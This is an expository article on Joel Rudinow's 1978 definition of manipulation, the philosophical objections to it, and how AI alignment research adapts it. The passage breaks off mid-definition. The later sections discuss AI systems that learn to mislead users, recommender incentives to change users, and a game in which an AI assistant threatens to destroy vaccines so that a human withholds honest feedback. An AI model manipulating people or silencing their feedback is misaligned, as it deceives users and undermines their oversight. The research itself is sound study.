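# Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation and its use in research on AI manipulation

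## Rudinow's definition and the argument for it

Moral philosophers use the word "manipulation" for ways of getting people to do things without either giving them good reasons or forcing them, such as guilt trips and misleading advertisements. The philosopher Joel Rudinow offered one of the earliest definitions of the term in "Manipulation", a 1978 article in the journal *Ethics*. On his account, a person attempts to manipulate someone by trying to change that person's goals, and so their behavior, through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Later philosophers dispute the definition, and AI researchers have cited it, notably in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on how AI systems that produce language can go wrong.

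The word "manipulation" comes from the Latin for "hand", and people still speak of manipulating a machine or a fractured bone. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates its first recorded English use for the psychological steering of people to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Rudinow opened his paper by complaining that philosophers had neglected the concept, which puzzled him because everyone he talked to knew at once what he had in mind and had examples "ready at hand". The political theorist Alan Ware made much the same complaint three years later.

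Rudinow wanted to know what people are doing when they manipulate each other in everyday life, as friends or spouses might. Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" for something more drastic, such as neuroscientists steering a man's desires through a chip in his brain. Todd (2013) observes in *Manipulation* that those neuroscientists certainly manipulate the man, but that it would be odd to call them manipulative in the way one might call a friend or a spouse manipulative.

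Rudinow noted that most people would distinguish manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion influences someone by giving reasons and evidence that they can weigh for themselves. In Todd's example, a charity worker named Rick asks Valerie for a donation and points to the moral reasons for helping people in need. Coercion influences someone by a threat or force strong enough that a reasonable person would give in, as when a robber named Cody makes Valerie choose between her money and her life. Neither man is manipulating Valerie, though both want her to hand over money.

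Deception is also closely related to manipulation. It means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Manipulators often deceive, but people also lie for reasons other than influencing what someone does, such as hiding an embarrassment.

Defining manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion would include far too much. Cohen mentions smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview, which influence people without argument or threat but which hardly anyone would normally call manipulative. A definition has to specify something that manipulators do, and Rudinow looked for it by examining cases.

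### Smith and the water tower

A man called Smith asks the admitting officer of a psychiatric clinic to take him in. He explains that he has just had another terrible fight with his wife and that, unless he is admitted, he will get drunk, start brawling, and end up in the emergency ward or in jail. The officer refuses because the clinic is already overburdened and admitting Smith would be an inappropriate use of it. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and create such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. He leaves and returns half an hour later with a police escort. The policemen report that they talked him down from the tower, and they suggest that the clinic keep him overnight for observation. The officer then admits him.

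Rudinow thought it "intuitively beyond question" that Smith had manipulated both the officer and the policemen. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that Smith used a different tactic on each. He changed the policemen's beliefs, so that they thought he might kill himself, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. He could hardly have done the same to the officer, because he had told the officer his plan. Instead, he changed the officer's situation, which Noggle calls situational manipulation. At first the officer could turn Smith away as a man who had quarrelled with his wife, but half an hour later the police brought Smith in as a danger to himself, and the officer had no workable way to refuse him.

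Smith also tries other methods before he starts climbing. He first pleads with the officer, giving a reason that the officer weighs and rejects. As he leaves, he makes a threat, but the threat alone does not move the officer either. He gets a bed only when he carries out the threat, with the unwitting help of the police.

Rudinow gives a second case, which involves no deception. Jones, who has not spent an evening at home in two weeks, is about to leave for his weekly poker game, which he is very fond of. His wife appears in a see-through nightgown and begins to seduce him. Jones protests that she has no real interest in sex and only wants to keep him from the game. She admits it immediately, adding that they both know how often they have had sex lately and that each knows the other knows. Jones still complains that she is trying to manipulate him, and his complaint makes sense even though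 she has hidden nothing. If manipulation were a kind of deception, he would be mistaken.

### From the first thesis to the final definition

Rudinow's first thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes from page 343 of the article, is that a person A attempts to manipulate a person S if and only if A attempts to influence S's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness of S. The definition is disjunctive, meaning that an act needs to meet only one of these conditions. This is attractive because it covers a wide range of cases. Smith deceives the policemen, Jones's wife plays on what she takes to be a weakness for sex, and "pressure" includes tactics such as nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not involve any falsehood.

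Rudinow then found the thesis too broad in two places, one of which concerns deception. A man stands at a fork in the road, and when travellers ask him the way to Pinsk, he knowingly sends them to Minsk. Todd, who retells the case with slight changes, supposes that the man earns a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk. He has influenced the travellers' behaviour by deceiving them, so he is a manipulator under the first thesis. Rudinow thought he was not one. Before they met him, the travellers wanted to reach Pinsk, and they still want to as they drive towards Minsk. The man took advantage of a goal they already had and did not try to change it.

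To exclude him, Rudinow narrowed the kind of influence that counts as manipulation. In his final definition, the manipulator attempts "the complex motivation" of the other person's behaviour (p. 346, quoted in Clarke and Oakley, 2024, *Where There's Hope, There's Life*). Rudinow uses this phrase to mean motivating people by a means that one presumes will alter their goals, usually by complicating them. The case of Jones, who wants to play poker, might be an example, since his wife tries to give him a competing desire rather than talk him out of liking poker.

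The other problem is that much pressure is not manipulative. A creditor who warns that he will go to court presses the debtor, and a robber with a gun presses much harder, but neither is obviously a manipulator. Rudinow answered that pressure manipulates only when the person applying it directs it at some supposed weakness, one that will leave the target unable to resist. "Playing on a supposed weakness" already covers that kind of pressure, so the definition no longer needed "pressure" as a separate item. If Rudinow's claim about weakness is true, removing the word excludes the wrong cases without losing any of the right ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the final version this way, taking the clause about weakness to cover tactics that work by pressure.

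Put as conditions, the finished definition runs as follows. A attempts to manipulate S if and only if:

1. A tries to motivate S's behaviour by a means that A presumes will alter S's goals, usually by complicating them; and
2. A tries to do this either
   - (a) by deceiving S, or
   - (b) by playing on some feature of S that A takes to be a weakness, one that will make S unable to resist.

Both numbered conditions must hold, but (a) and (b) are alternatives. An example from Clarke and Oakley's subject, the hopes of hospital patients, shows why the first condition is not enough. They argue that a patient who hopes for a cure adopts it as a goal, which makes the patient more willing to accept risky treatment. A doctor who encourages this hope may well expect to change the patient's goals. If the doctor does so honestly and without relying on any weakness, neither (a) nor (b) applies, so the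 doctor is not attempting manipulation. The doctor would be attempting manipulation if they exaggerated the chance of success to produce the same hope.

### What the wording requires

Rudinow defined attempted manipulation, so an attempt that fails still falls under the definition. If Jones sees through his wife and goes to his poker game, she has still tried to manipulate him. Success depends on what the target does, and Rudinow accordingly wrote that Smith had "successfully attempted to manipulate" the officer and the policemen. The word "attempts" also makes intention a requirement, so someone who weeps from real grief has not attempted to manipulate a friend, even if the friend cancels a journey as a result.

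A "supposed" weakness is one that the manipulator believes the target has, whether or not the target has it. For example, a salesman might believe that an elderly customer cannot bear to seem rude, and so stay in her living room until she signs. Even if she would be happy to tell him to leave, he has attempted to manipulate her, because he acted on a weakness he supposed her to have. By contrast, a shopkeeper whose advertised sale draws in a compulsive buyer is not playing on the buyer's compulsion if he doesn't know about it. Because this depends on the plan of the person exerting the influence, an observer who knows only what happened to the target may be unable to tell whether anyone attempted to manipulate them.

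An offer of money can change what a person wants to do without deceiving them. Under the same clause, it is an attempt at manipulation only if the person making it is relying on a supposed weakness in the recipient. Someone who presses a stake on a gambler, expecting the gambler to be unable to resist it, is therefore attempting manipulation, but an employer who offers ordinary wages is not.

"Weakness" is the loosest term in the definition, as the case of Smith's admitting officer shows. Smith did not deceive him about the plan, so the officer can be a target of manipulation only under (b). But nothing in the story suggests that the officer is vain, timid or easily tempted. Smith exploits the fact that someone in the officer's job cannot safely send away a man whom the police describe as a suicide risk. We can keep the verdict that Rudinow thought beyond question only if "weakness" covers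 constraints on a person's position as well as flaws of character. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, would instead call people in such cases victims of "maneuvering".

Rudinow's conditions omit several things that people associate with manipulation. They do not require harm to the target or a benefit to the manipulator. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and feels tempted to return, but she stays away because her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic on her. If Irving plays on a fear that he thinks she cannot master, he satisfies Rudinow's definition, though Tonya gains by it and Irving perhaps gains nothing. The conditions do not require secrecy either, since Jones's wife meets them while being frank. They also contain no moral term, so a separate argument is needed to show whether Irving did wrong in manipulating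 Tonya.

### A lie, a guilt trip and a threat

Suppose the man at the fork instead tells the travellers that a terrible accident has closed the road to Pinsk and that they had better go to Minsk. The lie makes them change their destination. Both conditions hold, so the man is attempting to manipulate them, although he was not when he merely pointed down the wrong road. Todd, who devised this variation, doubts the result. He thinks travellers who learned the truth would probably say that the man had duped them, not that he had manipulated them. The doubt has some force, because the two lies serve the same purpose and seem about equally crude. Anyone who shares Rudinow's view has to insist that it matters whether a lie changes people's aims or only the route they take.

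A guilt trip can satisfy the definition without any lie. Suppose a father wants his grown daughter to cancel a holiday. He knows that she feels guilty easily, so he tells her, truthfully, how lonely his evenings are when nobody calls. He hopes that her wish to escape the guilt will compete with her wish to go away, and he is relying on a tendency to self-reproach that he thinks she cannot resist. This is an attempt to manipulate her under (b), even if she sees exactly what he is doing and goes anyway. If he had told her about his evenings, perhaps in the same words, so that she could take them into account, and had not relied on her tendency to self-reproach, he would have been giving her a reason.

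When Cody demands Valerie's money or her life, he is coercing her, and neither alternative in Rudinow's definition applies. He does alter her goals, since she had no wish to give him anything a minute earlier. But he means what he says, so he is not deceiving her, and he needs no theory about Valerie in particular, because the threat would move almost anyone. Excluding his threat depends on reading "weakness" as something that makes the target easier to move than a reasonable person would be. If the ordinary fear of death were a weakness in Rudinow's sense, every armed robbery would be an attempt at manipulation. Later philosophers tried to draw the line more precisely, with Michael Kligman and Charles Culver proposing in 1992 that coercion uses incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. A threat to sulk for a week is far weaker than that, and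 it falls under (b) when someone directs it at a friend they believe cannot stand disapproval.

The definition gives a stranger result if Cody robs Valerie with a toy gun. He is then changing her goals through a false belief, so the definition, taken literally, implies that he is also attempting to manipulate her.

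## Objections to the definition and the accounts offered in its place

Later philosophers have objected to Rudinow's choice of cases, the vagueness of "weakness", the lack of a secrecy requirement, and the "or" between the two halves of his definition. Several proposed their own accounts, which have difficulties with other cases.

### Changing the person or changing the circumstances

Noggle discussed Rudinow in the first footnote of his 1996 paper. On his reading, Rudinow's manipulator maneuvers people into a situation where they have very few options. This changes the victim's circumstances and not the victim, and Noggle compared it to herding sheep. He used "manipulation" for influence that works on people from the inside, which he said is more like riding a horse or driving a car.

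The footnote fits the admitting officer, but not the policemen or Jones. It also leaves out Rudinow's condition about altering the target's goals. A defender of the definition could therefore accept Noggle's point about the officer and say that Smith manipulated only the policemen. The defender would then also not have to find a weakness in the officer.

Noggle later moved in the opposite direction. His 2021 category of situational manipulation includes what Smith did to the officer. Noggle compares the officer's position to that of legislators facing a wrecking amendment, which opponents attach to a bill so that its supporters will vote it down. He leaves open whether changing minds and changing situations are one phenomenon or two that share a name. Cohen thinks the 1996 restriction was a mistake, because it conflicts with common usage and because the two kinds of influence blend into each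 other. Much of the recent debate about manipulation concerns "nudges", such as placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria, which work by rearranging the setting where people choose.

In place of Rudinow's definition, Noggle proposed what philosophers now call a trickery account, on which manipulation works by inducing a faulty belief, desire or emotion. He pictured these three states as levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person believes there is most reason to do, so tempting someone away from that is manipulative. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her easier to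 bully. He tells her nothing false, but he gets her to focus on an irrelevant fact as she decides.

For Noggle, the ideals that count are those the manipulator holds for the target, much as a liar is someone who asserts what he himself disbelieves. A child who sulks, sincerely believing that his wishes matter more than anyone else's, is therefore not manipulating his parents. On Rudinow's definition, the child is attempting to manipulate them if he is counting on a parent who cannot bear sulking. Ordinary usage seems to favour Rudinow here, and Noggle concedes that some people find this implication of his account counterintuitive.

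The two accounts also differ over simple lies. Noggle considers every lie manipulative because it aims at a false belief. In Cohen's example, a passer-by asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen does not consider this manipulative, because the man needs no insight into the passer-by's mind and has no plans for him. Rudinow can agree, because the man is not trying to change the passer-by's goals.

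### What counts as a weakness

If squeamishness is a weakness, Rudinow's definition seems to make health officials manipulators when they use frightening pictures to discourage smoking. The officials want smokers to acquire a new goal and expect fear or disgust to bring this about. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites such images as non-rational influence that is not obviously manipulative, even when people learn nothing new from them.

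The best reply is that Rudinow meant a weakness that leaves the target unable to resist. Officials presumably expect many smokers to look at the picture and light a cigarette anyway, so they are not relying on a weakness of that kind. But this strict reading also excludes many guilt trips, because people often try one without being sure it will work.

Noggle can separate the cases by asking which way the influencer means to move someone. He imagines a person who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this "non-rational counselling" and does not think it manipulative. The anti-smoking pictures are likewise not manipulative if the officials believe that smokers fear the danger too little, but they would be if the officials thought that smokers already feared it more than the risk justified.

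Cheering up a friend is harder to classify. In *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), the philosopher Patricia Greenspan considers someone who draws a melancholy friend's attention to the good things in his life. The friend may want to dwell on his misfortunes, and telling him the plan might spoil it. If the person cheering him up relies on his being too suggestible to resist, the act meets Rudinow's definition. Greenspan is content to call this benign manipulation, and Rudinow could do the same. The case is an objection only for people who think that calling an act manipulative is always a criticism.

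Anne Barnhill tried to exclude such cases in 2014 by bringing in self-interest. On her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of ideals for them in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. This replaces "weakness" with a failure to meet a standard, and it explains why frightening a smoker into giving up seems acceptable. It fits less easily with Irving, whose manipulative tactic kept Tonya away from an abusive partner and so served her interests. Barnhill can reply that making people more afraid than the facts warrant is typically bad for them, even though it helped Tonya. Whether Irving's tactic counts as manipulation then depends on how broadly one describes it, because frightening people away from abusers may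 typically do them good.

"Weakness" can also seem too narrow. Greenspan points out that manipulators often exploit traits that their victims are proud of, such as politeness, sympathy or a sense of responsibility. In one of her examples, colleagues want a tenure candidate rejected but do not want to be seen criticising her themselves, so they put a woman known for high academic standards in charge of the committee. The woman may know exactly why they chose her, and may even share their opinion of the candidate, but she can still resent being their puppet. In a similar case from Cohen, a beggar follows a family until they enter a shop selling expensive chocolates, then approaches the father, who is in no hurry, has his hand in his pocket, and wants to set his children an example. The father gives, in keeping with his own values.

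Noggle's trickery account has trouble counting the beggar as a manipulator, since the father's beliefs, desires and emotions may all be free of fault. Rudinow's definition can include the beggar if a weakness is any trait that the manipulator expects to make the target unable to resist on that occasion. But generosity would then count as a weakness in a chocolate shop, so "weakness" would no longer mean a defect, and the definition would be less useful for separating manipulation from an ordinary appeal to someone's good nature.

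Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, uses three cases to argue that some manipulation leaves the target's reasoning entirely intact. He was arguing against the popular view that manipulators always bypass or subvert reason, but the cases also test Rudinow's definition.

- Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God, and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them, and kills himself.
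- A man plans to tell someone an enormous lie in two months' time. To win her trust he spends the intervening weeks giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie.
- A politician named Green cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, and wins the election. She then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose.

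Rudinow's definition covers James if James regards Jacques's conviction about meaning as a weakness that will prove fatal. It probably also covers the would-be liar, who wants his victim to believe falsely that he would never deceive her about anything serious. Green is the hardest of the three cases. If she says nothing misleading about her priorities, she is not deceiving anyone, and wanting popular policies is hardly a weakness. She also takes advantage of the voters' existing goals without changing them, as the man at the fork did with the travellers to Pinsk. Rudinow would have to say she is not manipulating the voters, whereas Gorin thinks she is.

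### Influence in the open

On the covert influence account, manipulation is influence that the target is not aware of, so Jones's frank wife is not manipulating him. Alan Ware suggested an early version in 1981. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, gave an especially influential one in 2019. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their definition of manipulation as "hidden influence", which people are not conscious of and could not easily become aware of. On their account, a manipulator exploits vulnerabilities in how people make decisions, which is close to playing on a weakness, but the exploitation must also be hidden.

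This suits cases in which people do not notice what moved them. Gorin describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to provide. He could tell her that 90 percent of patients survive it. Instead he tells her, also truthfully, that 10 percent do not, and she decides that it is too risky. She knows the figure but does not notice the effect of its wording. Rudinow's definition also covers the doctor if he supposes that she cannot resist the wording.

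The accounts disagree about tactics that everyone can see. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both as clear cases of manipulation and as problems for the covert influence account. Greenspan adds the example of a colleague who always raises serious administrative matters just before a class, with a show of agitation that tends to spread to his target. After a few such encounters the target learns to refuse, but Greenspan thinks the colleague is still manipulating the target to the extent that the agitation has an effect.

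One way to repair the account is to require that the manipulator's intention be hidden, rather than the influence. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always present intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield argues that they act in ways that let them deny their intentions. Neither version handles the teenager's case well, because he would be happy for his parents to know that he wants a phone.

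Those who think manipulation must be hidden could instead classify nagging as pressure rather than manipulation. This would keep a good explanation of why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people cannot reflect on an influence they have not noticed. But it would give up part of the everyday meaning of "manipulation", which Rudinow had set out to capture.

Openness therefore counts in Rudinow's favour, although his final definition does not cover every kind of open pressure. If the teenager whines for so long that any parent would buy the phone to get some peace, he is not relying on a special weakness in his own parents. Rudinow's first thesis would have counted this as manipulation because it is "pressure", but the final definition does so only if an ordinary limit to patience is a weakness.

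### What joins the two halves

Lying to someone and nagging them seem quite different, and joining them with "or" does not explain why one word covers both. Tom Tomlinson (1986), George Sher (2011), and Amulya Mandava and Joseph Millum (2013) nevertheless kept disjunctive definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that such a definition covers the variety of manipulation far better than either half alone. It also allows that there may be two sorts of manipulation with nothing deeper in common, but recommends accepting that only after a serious search for a link.

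Pressure alone is unlikely to provide the link. On the pressure account, some manipulation works by imposing unwelcome consequences that fall short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example in 1986 of a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Most supporters claim only that such pressure is one form of manipulation, so trickery can be another.

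Cohen also doubts that manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion on a single scale. He imagines a gang member who threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes, and a frivolous millionaire who offers the same man a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist than the threat, yet people would call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

Greenspan suggests that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception. Many real cases mix the two, as when someone exaggerates how much a teenager's friends will despise him for refusing a cigarette. But the friends could also pressure him without exaggerating, and a magician's misdirection involves no pressure. If manipulation required both elements, neither of these cases would count.

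Noggle proposes that manipulative trickery and manipulative pressure both work by getting people to make mistakes. He argued for this in 2020 in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, and he defends it in his 2025 book as the Mistake Account. Trickery makes people adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure, he argues, is manipulative only when it makes people act akratically, that is, against their own judgement of what is best. Suppose a man threatens to sulk for a week unless his sister lends him her car. If a week of sulking would be so unpleasant that lending the car is her best option, she makes no mistake by giving in. But she does make one if she thinks she should refuse and gives in anyway because she cannot face the sulking.

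The Mistake Account would give Rudinow's definition the unity it lacks. His second alternative concerns a weakness that leaves someone unable to resist, which could be read as akrasia, often translated as "weakness of will". His manipulator would then either give people false beliefs or stop them from acting on their own better judgement.

Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always produces a mistake. He cites Barnhill's example of a couple discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants. That partner asks the children who would like to go, and they cheer. The other partner now judges, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. Cohen considers this a clear case of manipulation in which the target chooses sensibly. He also imagines someone badgering an indecisive friend until the friend, anxious and irritated, picks the option that was already best for him.

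In 1996 Noggle could have replied that the first partner had only changed the other's circumstances. He can hardly say that now without treating situational manipulation as a separate phenomenon, and the Mistake Account would then leave it unexplained. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Noggle says it "remains to be seen" whether his claim about akrasia will convince people. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an exchange between him and Cohen for September 2026, with comments by four other philosophers in March 2027.

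Marcia Baron looked for the common element in the manipulator's character. In 2003 she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when, and for what ends a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is trying too little, as when someone lets a drunken guest drive home without trying to stop him. On this account, liars and naggers could share a fault even if their methods have nothing in common. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that coercion is also an excess of influence. So is pestering people with sound arguments after they have asked to be left alone, which seems intrusive but not manipulative. Baron's description may explain what is wrong with manipulative people, but it needs something like Rudinow's two alternatives to identify them.

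Some philosophers have concluded that the search for a common element is hopeless. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected to a range of features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient to make an act manipulative. Cohen's 2025 book develops a similar view, in which an act is more manipulative the more closely it resembles the clearest examples. The resemblance depends on features such as getting inside the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and lacking transparency. Cohen holds that the concept is unified by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism.

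If Ackerman and Cohen are right, deception and playing on a weakness are two important signs of manipulation, and no rewording of Rudinow's definition will make it fit every case. That would explain why people hesitate over the man who sends travellers to Minsk or the robber with a toy gun. It would also make disputed cases harder to settle, because people who disagree about whether Green is manipulative could be weighing the same features differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggested in 2022 that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable.

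## Definitions of manipulation written for AI systems

Zachary Kenton and five colleagues at DeepMind wrote *Alignment of Language Agents* about AI systems that act only by producing text. They were concerned with accidents, in which designers make a mistake in the training data or the objective and the system learns to mislead people although nobody wanted it to. They call a language agent's communication manipulative if:

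1. the human takes something in from the agent; and
2. the human's response
   - (a) is to the agent's benefit; and
   - (b) has at least one of these causes:
     - (i) something has bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
     - (ii) the human has come to have a faulty belief, desire or other mental state; or
     - (iii) the agent is putting the human under pressure, by attaching a cost to disobedience.

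Kenton and colleagues cite Rudinow once, as an example of a definition that uses "or" to cover different forms of manipulation. They take the three causes in their definition from later philosophers, through Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and also adapt that entry's list of tactics.

Kenton and colleagues' definition is closer to Rudinow's first thesis than to his final one, which covers pressure only when someone directs it at a supposed weakness. They list pressure separately and don't require a weakness. An agent that threatens to stop talking to a user therefore meets condition (iii), even if the user is hard to upset. They also drop Rudinow's condition about altering the target's goals. If the man at the fork earns a dollar for every car that reaches Minsk, he counts as a manipulator under their definition, because he profits from the travellers' false belief.

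The other big changes are that the agent doesn't need any intention and that the agent must benefit. Requiring a benefit separates manipulation from error. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle and gains nothing when the reader believes it, the chatbot has made a mistake. Designers can often check whether a response raised the system's reward, but they can't reliably check what the system intended.

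However, the objective does not reveal every source of manipulative behaviour. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a model can pick up such behaviour by imitating its training data. For example, a model trained only to predict the next word might produce a guilt trip because guilt trips are common in novels. The reader's compliance does not improve the model's predictions, so the guilt trip would seem to count as an error under the benefit clause.

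Kenton and colleagues admit their definition may be "too wide-ranging". It covers sad stories, plot twists, and jokes that depend on a momentary false belief. They suggest some of these might not count if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment. The definition also covers frightening pictures that help people stop smoking. They accept this breadth because, for safety, they would rather know about such behaviour even when it benefits the user.

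Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that a definition this broad would place too many requirements on designers. Klenk also thinks that a disjunctive definition makes it unclear what designers should fix. For example, a disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but do nothing about other kinds. The breadth matters less if the definition is used only to flag conversations for review than if it restricts what a system may produce, since it would then seem to forbid thrillers.

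### Whether a machine can attempt or suppose anything

Under Rudinow's definition, a manipulator *attempts* to motivate someone, *presumes* that this will alter the person's goals, and may *suppose* that the person has a weakness. It is not obvious that a language model does any of these things.

Marcia Baron proposed a weaker requirement in 2014. As Carroll and colleagues summarise her view, manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. They need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it. This covers people who would be shocked to be called manipulative, but a manipulator must still have an aim.

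In *Manipulative Machines*, Jessica Pepp and co-authors drop the requirement of intention altogether. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post about the paper, gives the hypothetical example of an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend interesting videos and measures interest by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing far-right videos that call for insurrection, because both sympathetic and horrified users keep watching them. The engineer did not expect this, yet the algorithm seems to be manipulating people.

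Simply deleting intention from the definition would include too much. In the same post, a man named Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles his ex-partner and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reasoning without manipulating him. Pepp and co-authors therefore require two things:

- the behaviour tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making; and
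- this tendency partly explains why the behaviour is there.

The algorithm recommends the videos partly because they keep people watching, but the stranger's face has nothing to do with its effect on Daniel.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, and not in order to reveal reasons to the target. Klenk first described this as "carelessness" and now calls it indifference. The account can apply to a machine if we consider the function of its output. A "watch next" button is manipulative, for example, if it serves to keep people watching rather than to show them reasons for watching. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues separately that whether someone has been manipulated does not depend on the manipulator's capacities. What Iago did to Othello's mind would be just as bad if Iago turned out to be a cyborg.

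Klenk's account covers more than Pepp's, because it does not require the influence to bypass anyone's reasoning. He recognises a risk that it will classify every generative AI system as manipulative. One test he suggests is to compare what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. It is hard to determine what the second output would have been.

Some computer scientists keep intention but define it in causal terms. Carroll and colleagues describe two versions:

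- Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner hold, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performs the action, had an alternative, and could expect no better result from any other action, given its own model of the world and its own utility function.
- Hal Ashton holds that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

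Both versions are hard to apply to a language model because researchers usually cannot directly observe its picture of the world or its utility function.

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) instead defines intention and belief in terms of behaviour. An agent intends to influence something if it would have acted differently had the effect already been achieved. It believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. One could interpret Rudinow's verbs in the same way. An AI sales assistant "supposes" that a user is too lonely to refuse if it acts as though it knew this and would drop the tactic if it learned otherwise. One could then apply Rudinow's definition to a machine without settling whether it has a mind.

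### Four axes and a causal diagram

Carroll and colleagues do not propose a definition of their own. They describe four axes along which definitions of AI manipulation can vary, and give problems for each:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. But it may never act on the incentive, and it could manipulate someone by chance without having one.
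- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve an objective. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this, but without it a definition would include harmful behaviour that a system tried once at random during training.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is unclear whether they must be unaware of the method, the training process, or the fact that a system is involved at all.
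- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. This requires a judgement about how their beliefs and preferences would have developed without the system, and whether that would have been better.

Carroll and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues and Noggle's encyclopedia entry but not Rudinow, so any influence from him would be indirect. Unlike him, they think manipulation probably has to be covert, because someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. But hardly anyone would say that Jones's wife coerced him if she kept him from his poker game and he resented it.

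Researchers often study the first axis with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. Decision nodes represent the system's actions, structure nodes represent other relevant variables, and utility nodes represent what the system is trained to maximise. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility.

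Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that earns a reward each time it shows a user some posts. Today's posts affect the user's state tomorrow, which affects tomorrow's reward. A system that maximises the sum of its rewards over time therefore has an incentive to change the user's state, while one that maximises only today's reward does not.

An incentive to influence people can be harmless. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe about maths, and would be useless without it. An account of manipulation therefore needs a criterion for which incentives are bad.

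### Incentives that leave the target worse off

Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, defines manipulation by its effect on the target. An agent has a manipulation incentive if it has an incentive to influence another player's action in a way that lowers that player's utility. If the influence raises the other player's utility, the incentive is a cooperation incentive. Ward says an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if switching to a non-optimal policy would have given that variable a different value, whichever optimal responses the other players made.

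Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in a conference paper with the same title, illustrate the problem with two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant, that make two types of vaccine. The assistants do not know in advance which type their humans prefer. The humans state their preferences, and the assistants then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of doses made of each type, a team's reward is θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much its human values the first type. One assistant can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines. The other team's human does best to give in and withhold honest feedback, so their own assistant never learns what they want.

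They propose having the assistant assume that the two humans want similar things. If the humans prefer different types but their values of θ differ by less than 1/18, the one who prefers the first type must have a θ below 1/2 + 1/18, or 5/9. For that human, 90 doses of the first type are worth less than 90 × 5/9 = 50, the value of 50 doses of each type. The assistant therefore does better by learning what the other human prefers than by silencing them. Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's post, asked whether this was only a temporary solution, since an assistant that had learned everything it could about its reward would no longer need the other human's honest feedback. Ward agreed that this was a problem.

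Rudinow would not call the threat manipulation. It does not deceive the human, who gives in because that is the sensible thing to do. Ward's informal version of the game, in which the assistant poisons the human to stop them from giving feedback, departs even further from ordinary usage. The incentive counts as manipulative in both versions because it harms the target, regardless of the method. By the same test, Irving would have no manipulation incentive when he plays on Tonya's fears to keep her away from an abusive partner, because he does not harm her.

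### Deception in structural causal games

The later definition by Ward and colleagues does specify a method. They use structural causal games, which resemble causal influence diagrams but include several decision-makers, each with its own utility. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
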